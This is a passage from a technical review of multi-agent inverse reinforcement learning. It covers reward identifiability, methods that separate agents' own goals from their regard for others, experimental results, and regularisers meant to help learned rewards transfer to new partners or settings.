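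Instead of looking for a single reward, one can ask for all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, known as the feasible reward set. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out this set for Markov games and show how large it can be. If an observer sees two hunters both hunting stag, and assumes a Nash equilibrium, the only conclusion is that neither hunter would gain by switching to hares alone. Payoffs for the other outcomes are almost unconstrained. Both of these games fit the observation:

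| | Both stag | First stag, second hare | First hare, second stag | Both hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Game 2 | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first game the hunters' payoffs are identical. The second resembles Chicken, because a hunter who commits to hares leaves the other with a choice between −1 and −10. The same observed behaviour therefore fits both a cooperative and a mixed-motive game, so a reward inferred from it could imply the wrong type of interaction.

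Rewards are easier to infer from agents that sometimes make mistakes, because how often they choose an action indicates how much better it is than the alternatives. Freihaut and Ramponi use the quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent chooses an action more often the better it is, given what the others do. Even then, an observer learns only the reward for each of an agent's actions averaged over its partner's actions.

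In the stag hunt, suppose the partner hunts stag 80% of the time. Let x be what the hunter gains by choosing stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the gain when the partner hunts hares. The true values are x = 1 and y = −3, so the average gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the hunter chooses stag about 55% of the time. From that frequency, an observer can deduce only that

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

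A hunter with x = y = 0.2, who does not care what the partner does, would behave in the same way. If a new partner hunts stag only half the time, the true hunter's average gain falls to −1 and it chooses stag 27% of the time, but the indifferent hunter stays at 55%. Watching the hunter with this second partner gives a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = −1, and solving both equations gives x = 1 and y = −3.

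Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general version of this for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. In some games, no amount of data from one fixed leader policy can guarantee that a leader who relies on the learned reward will do well. Their algorithm chooses leader policies that draw informative responses from the follower. After an initial exploration phase, the leader's loss shrinks roughly as 1/√K with K observations. In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, the algorithm matched or beat the alternatives they tried. The guarantee covers one-shot games with two players and a follower whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They leave open the case of games with many steps.

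If the effect of an agent's action on its reward does not depend on what the others do, an observer can learn one part of the reward without varying the partner. Freihaut and Ramponi call such rewards linearly separable, and the public goods game is an example. From player 1's choices, the observer can learn about the 2f − 4 coins that contributing adds to player 1's own payoff, but not about the 2f coins it receives when player 2 contributes, because that benefit never affects what player 1 should do. In a zero-sum game, the observer could infer the missing part from player 2's choices, because player 1 loses whatever player 2 gains. Outside zero-sum games, an observer could recover everything that explains player 1's behaviour and still not know how much a partner helps it by contributing.

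Two other papers also allow for a set of rewards instead of a single answer. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) returns all the plausible rewards when the data do not single one out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which studies single agents, builds a set from several imperfect demonstrators and cites earlier evidence that adding flawed demonstrations can narrow the possible rewards. A designer can then check whether a planned policy does well under every reward in the set, which is safer than trusting one of them.

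### MAMQL and its three environments

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, build the averaging into their method, MAMQL. Each agent has a marginal critic, which estimates the long-run value of each of its actions averaged over what the others are likely to do. With four cars and three actions each, a critic over joint actions needs 81 values per state, whereas a marginal critic needs three. Each agent's policy follows directly from its critic, with better actions more likely, so there is no separate discriminator. MAMQL then fits a reward to the condition

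average reward for the action, over the others' policies = critic's value now − γ × expected value of the next state

Many rewards can satisfy this condition, and a penalty on the reward function helps select one. In the stag hunt with one partner, the condition would be the same single equation in x and y.

Haynam and colleagues used three environments in which the agents' interests overlap to different degrees. In Gems, two agents collect gems in their own colour for 1 point each, or stand on purple gems at the same moment for six times as much. In Overcooked, two cooks each get 10 points whenever either delivers an onion soup. In Highway-Env, four cars cross a junction, and each gets 2 points for arriving and −4 for colliding. The baselines in the table are behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring a reward; MA-AIRL; and IQ-Learn MA, which extends a single-agent method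 by giving its critic every agent's actions.

| Average return | Gems (each agent) | Overcooked | Highway-Env |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 / 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| IQ-Learn MA | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators in Gems and Highway-Env, but reached only about half their return in Overcooked. In Gems, IQ-Learn MA pursued only the purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also collected gems of their own colours on the way. MA-AIRL's poor results are surprising, since it came close to the demonstrators in the paper that introduced it. Its performance may depend heavily on the environment or on careful tuning.

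Haynam and colleagues report that the error in MAMQL's learned rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. They measured error as the squared difference from the true reward. This measure also counts harmless shaping as error, so a baseline's large error does not prove that its reward would lead to bad behaviour. All the demonstrators were trained programs, which probably fit the method's assumptions better than people would. The experiments also did not change the partners or payoffs, so the learned rewards were tested only in the environments they were learned from.

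### New partners and new attitudes

To agent i, the others' joint policy π₋ᵢ is part of the environment, so agent i's actions lead to new states with probability

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. A new partner changes π₋ᵢ and therefore Pᵢ, just as a moved wall changes the routes through a maze. The definition of a disentangled reward covers this case in principle, as long as the true reward depends only on the state. A robot with a reward for reaching the charger can keep it when a pushy colleague replaces a polite one, although its policy will need retraining.

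A reward that depends on the partner's action, like the hunter's, does not meet that condition. The designer can often fix this by writing the reward in terms of outcomes. If the state after the hunt records whether the hunter brought home a stag, a hare or nothing, the partner affects only how likely each outcome is. This helps if the designer already knows what each outcome is worth. Someone inferring those values from a hunter with a single partner still has one equation and two unknowns, so the demonstrations have to include partners who behave differently from one another.

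A change in how much the agent cares about the others, however, alters the true reward. In the public goods game at f = 1.5, contributing costs an agent 1 coin and gives its partner 3. If the demonstrator's weight on others is λ = 1, contributing adds −1 + 3 = 2 to its reward, and a perfect inverse method would recover that 2. If the partner later becomes a rival and the appropriate weight falls to 0, contributing should be worth −1. The learned reward still assigns it 2, so an agent trained on that reward keeps contributing. A learned reward can meet the definition and still fail in this way, because the definition holds the true reward fixed.

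The number 2 is also not enough to work out the correction. It could come from an agent that values its partner's coins as much as its own, or from a selfish agent whose enjoyment of contributing offsets 3 coins. Only the first should stop contributing when its partner becomes a rival. MA-AIRL and MAMQL each return a single reward per agent, which already combines the agent's own goals with its regard for others.

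## Separating what an agent wants from how it regards others

A cook slides an onion across the counter to a colleague. She may like passing things, or she may want the colleague to have the onion. Let e be the reward she gets from passing in itself, b the colleague's gain from the onion, and λ the weight she gives that gain. Passing the onion is then worth e + λb more to her than keeping it. Suppose her choices are slightly random, with the log-odds of passing equal to this difference. If she passes 73% of the time when b = 1, an observer can conclude that e + λ is about 1, but not how much of that total comes from e and how much from λ.

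| What the colleague gains (b) | Cook who likes passing (e = 1, λ = 0) | Cook who cares about the colleague (e = 0, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | passes 73% | passes 73% |
| 0 | passes 73% | passes 50% |
| −1 | passes 73% | passes 27% |

Observing the cook with a second colleague who has no use for the onion would separate the two explanations. If the cook never made mistakes and always passed the onion to the first colleague, the test would work only if the second colleague gained nothing from the onion or lost by receiving it. If the cook's choices are noisy, the second colleague only needs to gain a different amount than the first. The caring cook would pass the onion 88% of the time to a colleague who gained 2, while the other cook would still pass it 73% of the time.

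The observer in this example already knows b. Usually the observer has to infer b from the colleague's behaviour, which also mixes two motives if the colleague cares about the cook. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching agents in enough different combinations can resolve this circularity.

### What a second group adds

In their model, each agent's reward is its intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the others. An intrinsic reward rᵢ(s, aᵢ) depends only on the state and the agent's own action, so agents help or hurt one another by changing the next state, for example by putting an onion within reach. The agents play a quantal response equilibrium. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its long-run value), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. Taking logarithms gives

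(1/β) log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢ r̄₋ᵢ(s) + γE[Vᵢ(s′) | s, a] − Vᵢ(s)

where r̄₋ᵢ(s) is the average intrinsic reward the other members collect in state s, and Vᵢ is the agent's long-run value of a state. An observer who knows β can read the left side from behaviour and has to work out the right.

Data from a single group can't identify the intrinsic rewards, even if every λ is known, because potential-based shaping can change them and Vᵢ absorbs the change. But the shaping term depends on the partners. Suppose a charger has potential 10, and a robot's move reaches it 90% of the time in a group where the partner steps aside and 50% of the time in a group where the partner doesn't. With γ = 0.9, the charger contributes 8.1 to the shaping term in the first group and 4.5 in the second. The robot's intrinsic reward for the move must be the same in both, so this shaping term can't go undetected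 in both groups.

A different potential in the second group might still restore the match. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore need a condition that rules out every such pair of potentials. For agent i in groups g and g′, let T(a, g) be the matrix of probabilities that action a leads from each state to each next state, given how the others in g behave. The condition is

rank of the matrix with one row of blocks [ I − γT(a, g)   I − γT(a, g′) ] for each action a = 2|S| − 1

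where I is again the identity matrix. The matrix has a column for each of the |S| states in each group, 2|S| in all. Its rank can never reach 2|S|, because a constant potential in one group always cancels its negative in the other, so 2|S| − 1 is the highest possible value. If the partners behave identically in both groups, the two halves of the matrix are equal and the rank is at most |S|. In words, the partners must differ enough in how they change the consequences of the agent's actions.

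The theorem concerns n + 1 agents who play in groups of n. If each agent appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the equilibrium policies determine every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to an added constant. Three groups can be enough. For example, with four agents playing in groups of three, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4} include each agent at least twice.

Suppose an observer overestimates λᵢ by δ. The equation for agent i then gains an extra term δ·r̄₋ᵢ(s), and the predicted policy stays the same only if something cancels it. The value function can't, because the rank condition lets it change only by a constant, while the extra term varies between states. The agent's own intrinsic reward can't either, because the two groups would need different corrections. The observer could also shrink the partners' rewards to offset the larger λᵢ, but that would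 change the predicted choices of the partners, each of whom the observer has also watched in two groups.

### Where the theorem needs more care

The argument requires the partners' rewards to vary across states. If each partner's reward is the same in every state, λ multiplies a constant and has no effect on behaviour, so an observer cannot infer from the agent's behaviour how it regards its partners.

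There is also an exception at the competitive end of the scale, which the paper doesn't discuss. When every agent has λ = −1, adding the same amount h(s) to everyone's intrinsic reward in state s changes nobody's total reward, however the agents are grouped, because each agent subtracts the others' average intrinsic reward from its own. For example, rivals who all enjoy a warm kitchen would never heat it, because the warmth gives none of them an advantage. An observer would see no sign that they like the warmth, and an agent built from the inferred rewards with λ = 1 might leave the kitchen cold.

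So demonstrations from pure rivals can fail to reveal the interests they share. At λ = −0.9, a tenth of h(s) remains in each agent's reward, so the theorem's conclusion can hold again. But detecting such a weak effect could take a lot of data.

The theorem also takes β as known, because doubling every intrinsic reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of the rewards. This ambiguity doesn't affect λ, which only compares one agent's rewards with another's. In the experiments, bounds on the rewards and assumptions about β fix the scale.

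### Inferring policies first and rewards second

Imperfect demonstrations make the rank condition hard to check. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead use Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which is how plausible each answer is before seeing the data, and returns a range of plausible answers.

1. For each group, infer the policies. The prior treats all actions as equally likely, and the observed actions shift it. The result is a sample of policies that could have produced the record.
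2. Draw candidate values of λ and the intrinsic rewards, and weigh each candidate by how stable the sampled policies would be under it. The weight is the candidate's prior plausibility times exp(−c × gap), combined across groups, where c sets how strictly to penalise instability.

The gap compares each agent's policy with its soft response, the choice probabilities that the candidate reward implies when the other agents behave as observed. Each agent's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, summed over states. The gap is the largest score among the agents.

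Suppose the first step shows that the cook passes 73% of the time to the colleague who gains 1 and 50% of the time to the one who gains nothing. If she cares about her colleagues and doesn't enjoy passing, her soft responses match both figures and the gap is zero. If she only enjoys passing, her soft response to the second colleague is 73% and the gap is about 0.12. With c = 50, this second explanation receives about 1/400 as much weight as the first.

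Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried two alternatives. One keeps the two steps but measures the gap by how much an agent could gain from switching to its best policy. The other, a direct method, calculates an equilibrium for every candidate reward and checks how well that equilibrium predicts the demonstrations. On their main benchmark, the direct method took 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 for the two-step method with the soft-response gap.

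### Results in random games

The main benchmark uses randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. Four agents, with weights drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, can form four different groups of three. Every method received a total of 200 demonstrated episodes of 1,000 steps, divided among the groups if the method used more than one. The table gives the error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

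| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, soft-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, best-policy gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct, through equilibria | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

If random guessing means drawing from the same range of −5 to 5, always answering λ = 0 would give an error of 0.5. MAMQL did worse, and the two-step method with one group did only moderately better. An error of 0.024 corresponds to being wrong by about 0.6 in λ. That is easily accurate enough to tell a strong altruist from an enemy. But in the public goods game at f = 1.5, an agent contributes once λ exceeds 1/3, so an error of 0.6 can reverse the prediction for a selfish agent.

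Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL to estimate λ and gave both methods the true β, but did not extend them to several groups. The scores of these two methods are therefore best compared with the other one-group results. The two-step method's own improvement, from 0.352 to 0.024, is better evidence that regrouping helps. Its error in the intrinsic rewards also fell, from 0.474 to 0.065 on the paper's scale.

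The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. This is probably because the bounds and priors exclude many of the shaping terms that the theory allows. In four-player games, however, the method's performance got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. Six agents could form 15 groups in these games, and using five of those groups already reduced the ambiguity substantially. Using more groups added information but left fewer demonstrations for each.

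When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly flat, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guessing. Demonstrators were also hard to interpret if they acted very randomly or almost perfectly consistently. The consistent ones make too few of the mistakes that show how strong a preference is.

### Building a kind cook from unkind ones

The second experiment tests whether a designer can keep the agents' inferred goals but change their attitude toward others. Three simulated chefs work in pairs in a small kitchen with 3,420 states. One gets a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All are selfish or mildly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. They can get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot.

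After inferring the intrinsic rewards from 1,000 episodes, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef in a pair with an AI agent that maximises

inferred reward of the chef it replaces + λ × inferred reward of its partner

They varied this λ from −8 to 8 while the other chef pursued only its own true reward. The last column below gives the gap between the partner's long-run reward and what it would have earned beside an agent that knew the true rewards.

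| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Partner-value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

With demonstrations from all three pairs, the partner's reward followed the ideal curve closely across the whole range of λ. With MAMQL's rewards, raising λ was meant to make the agent kinder, but it did not help the partner and sometimes hurt it. Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute this to incomplete separation of the reward's parts. Shaping may also contribute, because a reward learned from one pair can contain terms that cancel only while the partner behaves as before. An agent with λ = 8 behaves very differently from a mildly antisocial chef.

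The experiment is much stronger evidence about the intrinsic rewards than about λ. The designer chooses the new agent's weight, so the estimates of the chefs' own weights hardly matter. Those weights were also so close to zero that, if the error scale again runs from −5 to 5, always answering λ = 0 would have given an error below 0.003, lower than every method in the table. Still, the experiment changes the weight on one part of a learned reward and measures the effect on the partner, which none of the studies of separate critics and gradients did.

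### Whether the equilibrium has to be unique

Villin and Dimitrakakis state that a given reward function has only one quantal response equilibrium. They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), which proves uniqueness for weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. These are networks of two-player games in which the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. The result doesn't extend to games in general.

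Suppose two players each choose left or right and both get 1 if they match. If each chooses left with probability p, an equilibrium requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

For β up to 2, the only solution is p = 50%. Above 2 there are three solutions. At β = 3, they are about 7%, 50% and 93%. The game fits the paper's model if the next state records whether the players matched. In that case, with γ = 0.9, the threshold for β rises from 2 to about 2.2.

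The theorem doesn't require a unique equilibrium. Its proof starts from the logarithmic equation, which holds at every quantal response equilibrium, and uses the partners' observed policies. But each group has to stay at one equilibrium throughout the record. If a pair with β = 3 settles on left in half its episodes and right in the other half, the pooled record shows each player choosing left half the time. A method that treats the players' choices as independent would then infer that neither player cares about matching.

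The two-step method with the soft-response gap also checks only whether the observed policies are stable. The direct method is more vulnerable to multiple equilibria, because it calculates only one for each candidate reward. If it calculates the equilibrium at 7% when the demonstrators were playing the one at 93%, the true reward will look implausible.

Predicting new behaviour requires either a unique equilibrium or a rule for choosing among several. In the matching game at β = 3, two players at the same one-sided equilibrium match about 87% of the time. A robot that favours left and a new partner that favours right would match only 13% of the time, even if the designer had inferred both players' rewards perfectly.

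It's hard to tell how much this affected the experiments. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests, the demonstrators had β values of 0.1 and 0.05. Under the paper's formula, an action worth 1 more than another would be only 5–11% more likely, so behaviour would be close to random. Yet Villin and Dimitrakakis describe their prior, which favours small values of β, as an assumption that demonstrators are confident. That description fits if β divides the values instead of multiplying them, in which case the effective multipliers would be 10 and 20, far above the threshold in the matching game.

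### When a friend becomes a rival

The model gives each agent a single λ that applies to everyone else. Suppose the cook has a friend and a rival, both of whom gain 1 from an onion, and she passes one to the friend 73% of the time and to the rival 38% of the time. A single λ predicts the same rate for both, and the best fit is about 55%, which is wrong for both. The designer would at least be able to see the problem from the poor fit.

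Giving her a separate weight for each colleague fits the data but brings back the original ambiguity. The observations now give

e + λ(friend) = 1 and e + λ(rival) = −0.5

She might get nothing from passing itself (e = 0) and give her two colleagues weights of 1 and −0.5, or she might enjoy passing (e = 0.5) and give them weights of 0.5 and −1. We can tell which is true by watching her with the same colleague both when the onion is useful and when it isn't. If she passes a useless onion to her friend half the time, e must be 0, which also gives us both weights. Watching her with more colleagues doesn't help, because each one adds another unknown weight.

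The designer can also keep the estimate of e when a friend turns into a rival, but needs to estimate λ separately from the records before and after the change, since pooling them would produce a λ that describes neither period. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave weights that depend on an agent's history to future work.

The estimate of λ can also be wrong if agents don't know each other's intrinsic rewards. If the cook believes an onion is worth only half as much to her colleague as it really is, her λ of 1 looks like 0.5. A designer who then doubled her weight would be changing how much she cares about her colleague, when only her belief about the onion's value needed correcting. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies the related problem of cooperation without observing others' rewards.

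Another open question is whether the method works on people. The demonstrators were simulated, and their mistakes were exactly the kind built into the model. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their gap measures capture human irrationality. The method also requires the environment's transition probabilities. The kitchen environment they used was the largest that would fit in the graphics card's memory.

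*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these limits. Its method works from a fixed record of behaviour, without a model of the environment, and handles continuous movement. For each of an agent's actions, it estimates how much of each environmental feature will result, averaged over what the agent expects the others to do. It separately represents how much the agent values each feature. This separates the agent's goals from its expectations, which matters because either can explain an action. For example, a cook may keep an onion simply because she expects her colleague to drop it.

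Zhang and colleagues applied the method to recordings of animals foraging together and found different reward patterns for leaders and followers. They do not split these rewards into the animals' own goals and their regard for one another. They also do not claim to have found the one true reward, and the estimates cannot be checked against one because real animals' true rewards are unknown.

### Inferring help, teams and driving styles

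Psychologists and roboticists had already inferred social attitudes from behaviour, usually by assuming more about the agents' own goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. The model infers the goal that best explains the agent's actions, assuming the agent acts approximately rationally given its surroundings and its model of the other agents.

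Ullman and colleagues found that their planning model explained people's judgements better than a model based on visible cues. A cue-based model might treat movement towards someone as friendly and movement away as hostile, but such cues can mislead. For example, a fugitive trapped in a corner may have to run towards the pursuer to escape.

*Theory of Minds* (2019) extends inverse planning to groups, where an observer must also infer who is cooperating with whom. A single λ for each agent cannot represent these relationships.

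Wilko Schwarting and colleagues applied the idea to traffic in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019). They describe each driver by a social value orientation, the kind of angle that McKee and colleagues used as a training target. An autonomous car estimates other drivers' angles by observing them as it drives, then uses the angles to predict, for example, who will make room for a merging car. Including the angle reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%.

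Drivers are a favourable case because most of them want similar things, such as making progress without crashing. If a designer can treat these goals as known, the main thing left to estimate is the angle. But a driver who leaves a gap because she is in no hurry looks just like one who wants to help. The onion example has the same problem, which will cause trouble wherever people's own goals differ more than the designer assumes.

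### No single summary suits every task

An agent that only has to respond well to others may not need to know their rewards. It can instead learn a compact summary of whatever about them helps it choose its next action. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of summary, each trained to predict one of the following: the opponents' next actions, their current observations, the future state of the environment, or the agent's own future rewards.

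Each summary did poorly in at least one of four environments. Predicting future rewards worked best of the four summaries in a predator–prey game and in a food-gathering game with mixed motives, but did poorly in a simplified form of poker. Predicting the opponent's observations worked well in poker, which makes sense because those observations include the hidden card. Predicting actions was generally weak, but was competitive with the other summaries in a football task.

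Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues then trained an agent to weight all four summaries according to what helped it earn reward. The mixture matched the best single summary in the predator–prey game, beat all of them in food-gathering and football, and did slightly worse than the best one in poker. Every method tended to do worse against opponents it hadn't met in training, but the mixture generally matched or exceeded earlier methods against them.

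Even a perfect estimate of an opponent's intrinsic reward and its weight on others would not reveal its hidden card, which is the information a poker player needs most. The learned summaries help an agent respond to the opponents it faces, but they contain no λ that a designer could change if one of those opponents became a partner.

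## Choosing a regulariser, and what each one protects

A regulariser selects among the rewards that fit the demonstrations using a general criterion, such as small weights or simple features. That criterion may have nothing to do with which reward is true.

Suppose an agent's true reward is its own gain, x₁. The designer doesn't know this and fits a reward of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is the partner's gain. In the cooperative data both agents always gain the same amount, so x₂ = x₁ and any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. A common regulariser penalises w₁² + w₂², which among these weights is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. The designer then moves the agent to a competitive setting, where x₂ = −x₁. The learned reward is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₁ = 0 for every outcome, so the agent has no reason to prefer winning.

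The penalty's effect also depends on the units. If the designer records x₁ in dollars and x₂ in cents, a tiny weight on x₂ has the same effect as a large weight on x₁, so the penalty puts almost the whole reward on the partner's gain, which would make the agent try to lose in competition.

Competitive demonstrations add the condition w₁ − w₂ = 1, which together with w₁ + w₂ = 1 leaves only (1, 0). A small penalty on the weights might still shrink them to (0.95, 0), but that reward ranks every outcome correctly. No generic penalty on the cooperative data could have replaced the competitive demonstrations.

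Regularisers can still protect against other changes. Some act on the reward as a whole, some on its components and some on the policy.

### Limiting what the reward can depend on

A learned reward can fail in a new setting because it has absorbed details of the old one. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much detail gets through. They modify AIRL, the adversarial method in which a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the policy's. An encoder first turns each state s into a noisy code z, and the discriminator's reward terms depend on the state only through such codes. Training enforces

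average of KL(E(z | s) ‖ r(z)) ≤ I_c

where E(z | s) is the distribution of codes for state s, r(z) is a fixed bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and I_c is an information budget. An encoder that gives every state the same curve r(z) costs nothing and reveals nothing. One that centres the demonstrator's states on +1 and the policy's on −1, with the same spread, costs 0.5. The best guess from the code is then right 84% of the time.

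The weight on this penalty rises when the penalised quantity exceeds its limit and falls when it doesn't. In a related imitation experiment, a large fixed weight sped up early learning but led to worse final performance than an adaptive weight.

To test transfer, Peng and colleagues learned a reward in a maze and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. One variant keeps the noisy code but removes the budget. Another adds a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in a discriminator's output between similar inputs.

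| Method | C-shaped maze | S-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 | −0.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| Noisy code without a budget | −25.5 | 62.3 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| Bottleneck with gradient penalty | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Demonstrator | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-shaped maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck, but in the S-shaped maze only the two together matched the demonstrator. The bottleneck's lead there over the noisy code without a budget was small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 33 to 39.

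These mazes contain a single agent. A bottleneck would not choose between x₁, x₂ and their average in the two-feature example, because all three carry the same information in the cooperative data. With several agents, a tight bottleneck might also drop details that rarely matter in training, such as whether the partner is a rival when few episodes include one.

Yoo and Seo (2022), in *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regularise the shaping term instead. They tie its potential to empowerment, a measure of how strongly the agent's choice of action influences the next state, and let it vary with the current sub-task. They report successful transfer to robot-arm scenarios that were not in the demonstrations, again with one agent. A partner who blocks the agent's way reduces its influence, so a potential fitted with one partner could be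 wrong with another.

### Requiring one reward to fit every group

Suppose 40 demonstrations reach a goal by one route, 10 by a second and 1 by a third, although all three routes are equally good. A learner that pools the demonstrations can fit these counts by giving the first route a reward 3.7 higher than the third, since exp(3.7) is about 40. That difference reflects only which route was popular, and it will mislead an agent if a wall later blocks the popular route.

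Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the groups separate and add a penalty for each. In its simplest form, the penalty for group e is

(average learned reward of group e's demonstrations − average learned reward of the behaviour the model predicts)²

In the example, the penalty is zero for all three groups only if the three routes have equal learned rewards. Under the pooled reward, the single demonstration of the third route produces about 90% of the total penalty, so the learner can't ignore it.

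Ovinnikov and colleagues tried this in a small grid with three groups of very different sizes. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the learned reward fitted the demonstrated paths, much as it did with no penalty. With the invariance penalty, it reflected all the routes. The comparison relies on pictures of the learned rewards and includes the ordinary penalty at only one strength.

They then learned rewards for simulated robots, randomly changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies. The results for AIRL on four of the robots were as follows.

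| Penalty on the reward | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| Smoothness | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| Invariance | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |

For the first three robots, a smoothness penalty that ignores groups produced most of the improvement. Only the humanoid results clearly support invariance. The scores without a penalty may also be unusually low, because Ovinnikov and colleagues learned the rewards with SAC, the algorithm to which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes poor transfer.

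The best penalty strength differed between robots, and the researchers chose it for each one from the results. A designer preparing for a setting that doesn't exist yet has no such results to use. The demonstrations in the robot tests differed because of random noise in the actions, so only the grids test what happens when demonstrators have different preferences. All of these experiments involve one agent at a time.

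### Keeping the components apart

When a designer splits a reward without knowing its parts, some rule has to exclude useless splits such as two identical halves. The rule in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* is that an agent should be able to collect one component without collecting the others. If πᵢ is the best policy for component i, the method maximises

Σ (what πᵢ collects of component i) − Σ (what πⱼ collects of component i, for j ≠ i)

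Suppose an agent has time to reach only one of two chargers, each worth 1. Giving each charger its own component scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Splitting each charger's reward equally between the two components scores 0, because each policy collects as much of the other component as of its own. Putting both chargers in one component and nothing in the other scores at most 1.

A component can still be empty at the end of training. If it falls to zero before its policy has learned to collect any reward, the policy has nothing to learn from and the component can stay at zero. In a grid with a reward in each corner, one run put all four rewards into a single component and another split them three to one.

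The researchers made collapse rarer by giving the most weight to the component with the lowest value. If two components are currently worth 1 and 0, their weights are about 1.2 and 8.8. They also trained four decompositions each time and kept the highest-scoring one, which helps because collapse lowers the score.

In three Atari games, the reward was changed so that the player could earn it only in one region of the screen. An agent that chose among the component policies learned faster in two of the games than one that chose ordinary actions, and it ended at a similar level. With the original rewards, it also learned faster in those two games but ended at a lower level.

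These are single-player games. If a designer used the rule to separate an agent's own gain from its partner's so that each could be reweighted, it could merge them instead. In the public goods game at f = 3.5, contributing adds 3 coins to the agent's holding and 7 to the partner's. A policy that pursues either gain also collects the other, so two separate components score 3 + 7 − 7 − 3 = 0. If one component holds all 10 coins and the other is empty, with a policy that contributes half the time, the score is 10 − 5 = 5, so the objective would favour merging the gains. At f = 1.5, where the gains conflict, separate components score higher, by 4 to 1.

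Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, separate components by the information they use. Each component depends on the state through a mask, which gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. Training minimises

α(total reward − sum of components)² + β Σ log(size of mask i) − γ Σ log(part of mask i that mask j lacks)

where α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The terms make the components add up to the reward, keep each mask small and keep the masks different from one another. The last term rules out splits such as the whole reward in one component and zero in the other, and Lin and colleagues found it critical.

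Lin and colleagues tested RD2 in a grid game with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2. An agent that reaches the treasure just as the monster hits it receives 0 in total. Although RD2 had trained only on totals, it predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster in that case. The separation was less clean in Atari. In Gopher, a reward of 0.8 for catching the animal came out as 0.61 in one component and 0.21 in the other. Agents trained on the components learned faster than the alternatives after a slow start. Lin and colleagues did not test changed rewards, and they left games with several agents to future work.

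RD2 could also fail on the two-feature example. It could fit the cooperative data with two components, 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂. Each component depends on one feature and the features differ, so the split satisfies all three terms, but the components still sum to zero in competition.

### Keeping behaviour near a reference

Other regularisers leave the reward alone and restrict the policy. The agent maximises

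expected reward − ρ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where π is its policy, τ is a reference policy and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. (The Diplomacy papers below write λ for ρ, but it is not the weight on others.) In a single decision, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(reward of a / ρ).

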